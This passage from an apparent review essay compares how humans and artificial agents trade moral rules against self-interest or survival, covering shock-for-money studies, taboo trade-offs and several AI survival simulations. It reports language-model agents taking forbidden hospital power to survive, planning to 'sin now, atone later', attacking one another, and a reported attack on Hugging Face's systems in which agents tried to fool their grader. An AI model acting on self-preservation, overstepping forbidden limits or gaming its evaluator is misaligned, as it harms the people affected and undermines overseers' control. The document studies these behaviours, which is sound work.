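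*Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* repeated the task online with imaginary shocks and money. People chose the option with fewer shocks in 46% of trials when the shocks were for someone else and in 37% when they were for themselves. Crockett found a difference in the same direction, but people here still took the money in more than half the trials where the shocks were for a stranger.

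Lukas Volz and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, also replicated Crockett's result. When they reversed the task, so that people could accept shocks to earn money for someone else, people were very reluctant to do it. People therefore seem to dislike profiting from another person's pain without generally caring more about others than about themselves. A single weight on others' welfare would miss this difference. A weight on harming others would fit better, and so would a constraint that people break when they stand to gain enough.

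The way these experiments pay people may also distort the results. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, a recent study using the same task, the experimenters told people that they would carry out only one randomly chosen decision, so each choice had little chance of taking effect. According to Chen and Schonger, this makes people look more generous than they would if every decision counted. It should raise the price they put on a stranger's pain more than the price they put on their own, because a stranger's pain involves duty. Some of the gap that Crockett found could therefore come from the method, but measuring how much would require varying the odds in the shock task itself.

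Experiments with wholly imaginary choices may be even less reliable. *What we say and what we do* compared real and hypothetical choices about whether to hurt someone for money, and found that personal gain counted for more when the money and the pain were real. So someone who has never faced a threat but says he would rather die than lie is probably overstating what he would do.

### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

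The psychologist Philip Tetlock studies sacred values, which people refuse to compare with ordinary goods such as money. He calls an exchange of a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two sacred values a tragic one. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either pay for a boy's liver transplant or save the hospital a million dollars. People thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. But when he had to choose between two sick children, they thought better of him if he took a long time.

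A witness who must choose between his own life and an innocent man's seems to face a tragic trade-off. If so, people should respect him for agonizing over the choice, whereas they would despise him for agonizing over a bribe. The acquaintance in Kant's example, who lied in court for his own advantage, made a taboo trade-off, which helps explain why Kant expects people to be disgusted by him.

Trade-offs are harder to classify when the danger is small. Roofers accept extra risk for extra pay and few people are outraged, so most people seem to accept trading small risks to one's own life for ordinary goods like money. A witness who lied under oath to escape certain execution would probably seem tragic, but one who lied to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying would probably seem to have betrayed the accused for very little. If so, a person must judge how much danger he is in before he can tell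 which kind of trade-off he faces, and people who say they never weigh their lives against moral rules are already doing so roughly.

Other research also suggests that sacred values are less absolute than people claim. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that people who said they would never trade off a value often changed their minds when asked to think of counterexamples. They were also more willing to accept a trade-off if the harm was small or improbable. These results fit a threshold constraint or a large weight better than a hard constraint, though some people may have changed their answers only because the experimenter pressed them. Tetlock noticed that people will accept a taboo trade-off if someone presents it as a tragic one, for example by explaining that the million dollars would save other patients. The witness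 could likewise tell himself that he is lying for his children's sake.

### Common behaviour and good reasons

If researchers could measure every person's *w* exactly, they could predict who would testify, but they still couldn't tell whether anyone should. Even if the average volunteer will let a stranger be shocked for 67p, that doesn't make it permissible to accept 70p.

Behaviour does bear on some moral claims. Kant says the man could refuse to lie, and the rescuers, some of whom had been ordinary people, are evidence that people can put a moral requirement before their own safety. But the fact that one person could do this doesn't prove that a more frightened person could.

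How common such courage is matters more to whether a killing can be excused than to whether it is permissible. If hardly anyone could show the heroism that Lord Hailsham expected in *Howe*, it would seem harsh to punish a man for lacking it. The shipwrecks give some support to this worry, though they more often involve people who failed to give up a place than people who killed, and they give no reason to think that the killing is permissible.

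The experiments also cannot settle which of a person's choices express their real values. People are more generous when they are unlikely to lose anything by it. An economist might say that only choices made with something to lose reveal what people care about. Socrates, who told Crito to trust the judgement of the man who was not about to die, would probably say the opposite, and the data are consistent with both views.

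## Artificial agents built to survive and tested on ethics

Researchers can give a computer program a number that represents its life and remove the program from a game when the number reaches zero, whereas they cannot threaten a human volunteer with death. They can also repeat the game many times, and when they have written the program's objective themselves, they have less need to guess why it acts as it does. However, the design of the game can determine the result in advance. If every ethical option is dangerous and the program is built to avoid danger, it will seem to give up ethics to survive. To find out whether the program treats ethics as a constraint or as a weight to be traded off against survival, an experimenter has to keep the wrong act the same, increase the danger of refusing to commit it, and see whether the program ever does.

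### Ethical terms and constraints in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and gradually learns which actions bring the highest total. The simplest way to include ethics is to add a term to the reward. The agent then learns to maximise the expected value of

task reward + *w* × ethical reward,

which is a weighted model with the task in place of survival. A constrained agent instead maximises the task reward alone, while keeping its expected number of violations below a set limit. Another method, called shielding, blocks individual actions that would break a rule before the agent can take them. Shielding comes closest to a hard constraint, since a limit on the average still allows some violations.

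*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews far fewer papers that use constraints than papers that use ethical rewards. Its tables list 22 papers that change the reward, 13 that use multi-objective learning (which treats ethics as a separate objective alongside the task), and only three that use constrained or safe learning. The categories overlap, and the review gives its total as both 62 and 48, so percentages would mean little. The reviewers class a system as deontological if it specifies social norms and then optimises a utility function. Five of the 12 papers they class this way are also listed as changing the reward, and in such a system a rule against lying may be only a penalty for lying.

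### The Odyssey

In *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025) built a text adventure in which players try to stay alive. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o writes each scene and offers four actions. A separate copy of GPT-4o decides which actions are fatal and how ethical each one is. The players were two small neural networks and a third copy of GPT-4o. After 1,500 increasingly dangerous training scenes, each player faced 300 test scenes covering every level of danger.

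No player was rewarded for acting ethically. Each estimated its chance of surviving each action, and the networks took the action with the highest estimate. In the weighted model, their *w* was 0. If such an agent does something kind, this shows only that the action gave it the best estimated chance of survival.

Waldner and Miikkulainen used a single danger setting to control both how deadly a scene was and how hard its ethical decision was. If a player had behaved worse in dangerous scenes, they could not have told whether the danger or the harder decision was the cause. Their ethical scale ran from 0 for cruelty to 100 for love. Selfishness scored 20, altruism 95, and self-preservation 50, the same as a neutral act.

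At medium danger, choices that led to survival averaged 52 out of 100 and fatal ones 42. The difference was not significant at low or high danger. In the final test, no player became less ethical as danger rose. GPT-4o became slightly more ethical, but danger accounted for little more than 1% of the variation in its scores. According to the paper's introduction, one of the networks turned to unethical behaviour under danger, but the paper's own table shows almost no correlation between the two.

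GPT-4o was also by far the best at predicting which actions were survivable, which surprised Waldner and Miikkulainen. It may have done so well because copies of the same model had written the stories and decided who died.

The Odyssey could not have detected a hard constraint either, because its "deontological" score is 1 for any choice that scores above 50 on the ethical scale and 0 for any other. This defines duty as a cut-off on a scale of value, so a choice that scores 50 or below can never count as dutiful.

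### Taking power from hospitals

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, gave their agents a rule that they could break. In their game, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of the same language model try to survive for 13 turns. Each copy loses one unit of power a turn and drops out when it has none left. It can draw up to five units at a time from a shared battery, or take ten from a power grid. According to the prompt, the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and using it is forbidden because it directly harms people.

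Of the 11 models tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever used the grid, even when power was scarce, while the worst models used it up to 36 times in a single game. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five models. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, used the grid an average of 19.7 times when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce.

The increase fits a weighted model, but the figure of 19.7 does not. When power was plentiful, every agent started with enough to last all 13 turns. Using the grid would not have helped it survive, so even a tiny weight on ethics should have stopped it from doing so. Perhaps the agents treated power as worth collecting for its own sake, or misjudged how much they needed.

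Even in the scarcest games, all four agents would have survived without doing wrong if each had drawn 2.5 units from the battery. They hardly ever shared power, though, and only about half of the agents that behaved ethically survived. An agent could still face a conflict between ethics and survival if the others drained the battery first. But one use of the grid gives an agent four times the 2.5 units it needs, so four uses would have saved the whole group, and Qwen's agents used it about 31 times.

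A model that never uses the grid might have a hard constraint or a very large weight. The game provides no way to tell which, because the forbidden act always offers the same ten units. The model may also have avoided the grid only because the prompt told it to, and would have used it if the prompt had merely mentioned the hospitals.

### Guilt before and after the act

Mohammadi and Yavari then gave two of the worst models a simulated conscience. After an agent used the grid, the program raised a number labelled "cortisol". Once the number was high enough, the program added a message to the agent's next prompt telling the agent that it felt guilty and had an impulse to put things right. A second number, for satisfaction, rose when the agent shared power or joined the others. In the scarcest games, Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the grid fell from 69% of turns to 15% with these signals, and Qwen's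 fell from 60% to 13%. Some agents apologised and gave power away.

For comparison, Mohammadi and Yavari put similar moral and emotional directions into the prompt from the start. Some agents then planned to take the power first and make up for it afterwards, which Mohammadi and Yavari call "sin now, atone later". The argument that a consistent agent needs a single exchange rate likewise assumes that a later good deed can make up for an earlier wrong. A deontologist would object that making amends to another agent does nothing for the hospital.

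The average number of times that the four agents used the grid in a game was:

| Model and power supply | Directions in the prompt | Simulated feelings | Simulated feelings and a memory of past guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, plentiful | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, plentiful | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

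Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that simulated feelings work much better than directions. Without the added memory, however, feelings clearly worked much better only for Qwen when power was scarce. Gemini did almost equally well with either under the same conditions, and both models did better with directions alone when power was plentiful.

The bottom right-hand figure, 3.9, is close to one use per agent, which would be just enough for each to survive without touching the battery. Guilt seems to have stopped the agents from taking more than they needed, but not from stealing to survive. It could hardly have prevented the first theft, because the message arrived only afterwards. A hard constraint would have to stop an agent before it did anything wrong.

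### Other tests of survival

The models in DECIDE-SIM date from 2024 and early 2025. Their makers have since replaced them with much more capable ones, so the results are poor evidence of how current systems would behave.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from this period or slightly later, two of which were also in DECIDE-SIM. Each model played games in which it repeatedly chose between cooperating with a partner and exploiting it. In some games, the run ended early if the model's payoff fell too low. Every model cooperated more often when a story made cooperation the ethical choice, for example because the two players had signed a contract, than in a version without a moral story. The share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for Qwen 3 to 76.3% for GPT-4o mini.

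Here ethics and survival did conflict. With the moral stories, GPT-4o's rate of cooperation rose from 20% to 68%, but it stayed above the minimum in only 54% of the rounds where a bad choice could have ended the game, down from 100%. Qwen 3 cooperated least and stayed above the minimum every time. No model behaved morally throughout, which suggests that none had a hard constraint against all the wrongs in the stories. But the averages combine breaking a contract, violating users' privacy and selling a polluting product, and a model could have a strict rule against one of these and no objection to another. They also combine games with and without the threat of an early end, so they do not show how much that threat affected the models' choices.

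The rules of a game can make harming others more or less useful for survival. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), six agents build things together, and every ten turns the one that has contributed least is eliminated, so sabotaging a rival is as useful as working harder. Four of the six will be eliminated however well they behave, whereas all four agents in DECIDE-SIM could have survived.

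An agent may also protect itself without wronging anyone. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes agents that had to cross a lethal zone to fetch treasure. GPT-4o agents often stopped at the edge or turned back, while Claude and Gemini agents kept going. Turning back is disobedient but harms nobody, so it is poor evidence of how an agent would treat the accused. In other runs, agents low on energy attacked each other and said they had no choice, which is closer to the witness's situation.

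Newer agents have broken rules when their survival was not at stake. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the computer systems of the company Hugging Face during a test in the summer of 2026. Much of their activity was aimed at understanding or fooling the system that graded them, although investigators also found agents that refused or held back. Because an agent can do serious wrong in pursuit of a task, a test that threatens its existence should also check how it behaves when nothing threatens it.

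### A weight and a ranking on the same bridge

Lisa Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), compares two ways of building ethics into a simulated delivery robot. The robot has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the river and drown unless the robot rescues them, and it might knock others off the bridge on its way. The robot risks only a late delivery, so the experiment doesn't measure how much an agent would do to survive.

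One robot maximised a weighted sum of its delivery reward and an ethical reward, which was positive for rescues and negative for pushes. An algorithm calculated the smallest weight on the ethical reward that would always make the ethically best behaviour the most rewarding. This was 0.53 from one starting point but 3.56 to cover every possible position, because turning back must be more rewarding than finishing the delivery even when the robot is one step from its destination. Dargasz trained the robot with a weight of 3.45. A weight chosen this way is meant to reproduce a strict priority for ethics, which a finite weight can do if the possible gains are limited.

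The other robot learned from a simulated moral judge that it had one duty to rescue people and another not to push them, and that rescue came first. A shield enforced the second duty by blocking any step with an estimated risk above 0.8, unless this conflicted with a rescue. In 1,000 runs, the results were:

| | Weighted robot | Robot with ranked duties |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
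| Runs in which someone needed rescue | 874 | 631 |
| Rescues | 874 | 631 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 0 | 44 |

The weighted robot had learned where people usually fell in, so it waited there before anyone fell. The robot with ranked duties carried on with its delivery, and the run ended when it finished. This often happened before anybody needed help, so it made fewer rescues, although it saved everyone who fell in while it was still working. The weighted robot also had an incentive to wait, because it earned a reward for pulling someone out and none if nobody fell in.

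They also differed when one person was drowning and another stood in the way. The weighted robot waited briefly for the bridge to clear, because pushing was heavily penalised and delay was not, and still arrived in time. The other robot pushed the person off in all 44 such conflicts. The weighted robot did better on these figures, but Dargasz points out that it relied on information about how quickly people drowned in the simulation. The moral judge did not have this information, so Dargasz thinks it was reasonable to put rescue first.

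The ranking also stayed the same when the odds changed. Dargasz started the second robot in the same conflict 1,000 times, with a 10% chance of drowning at each step and a 50% chance that a collision would push someone off. It saved 761 people and pushed 456. When she raised the chance of drowning to 30%, it saved 413 and still pushed 450. She accepts that such a robot should probably be able to take probabilities into account. When she moved the place where people fell in, both the weighted robot and the robot with ranked duties kept going to the old place. The weighted robot rescued 61 people in 791 emergencies, and she had to calculate a new weight and train it again. The robot with ranked duties rescued 99 in 396, but she could fix this by retraining one component.

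A constraint can also make an agent fail at its task if the agent learned the task without it. In another version, someone permanently blocked one of two bridges. A robot that had learned its route without the shield kept trying to cross the blocked bridge once the shield was switched on, and made no deliveries in 1,000 runs. A robot trained with the shield used the other bridge and delivered every time.

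### When copies survive or die out

In the model that Brennan and colleagues analyse, survival means that a lineage of copies continues, though individual copies may fail. Every copy chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these choices, and only the copies that made it reproduce.

Suppose the environment rewards doing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. A single copy has the best chance of surviving if it always does the task. But a lineage in which every copy does so will die out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule. In a situation where the environment never rewards the task, the lineage does best if no copies do it. The same process can therefore favour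 a trade-off in one situation and something that looks just like a hard constraint in another.

An agent with fixed weights cannot adapt in this way. Suppose that following the rule scores 4, completing the task scores *v*, and the agent does the task with probability

1/(1 + e^(4 − *v*)).

It breaks the rule about 5% of the time when *v* is 1, half the time when *v* is 4, and more than 99% of the time when *v* is 10. This happens even if people never reward it for breaking the rule. (The numbers are illustrative.)

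Brennan and colleagues contrast this agent with one that learns how often each choice is rewarded. Suppose it starts as if it had seen one reward for each choice, then sees 98 rewards for following the rule. It will break the rule 1% of the time. If someone retrains it where only the task counts, it will take 98 rewards for breaking the rule to raise this to 50%. More experience of following the rule would make the training harder to undo, but violations can become common long before they reach 50%. If the agent forgets old experience, violations will increase sooner.

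A hard prohibition is the limiting case, in which the agent starts so certain of the rule that no experience can change it. Brennan and colleagues find that such a prohibition can be worth having when a single violation could get the agent taken out of use, although a mistaken prohibition can also be harmful. They acknowledge that selection favours whatever the environment rewards, whether or not it is right. If Kant's ruler spared only the witnesses who testified falsely, a lineage of witnesses that adapted to experience would learn to lie.
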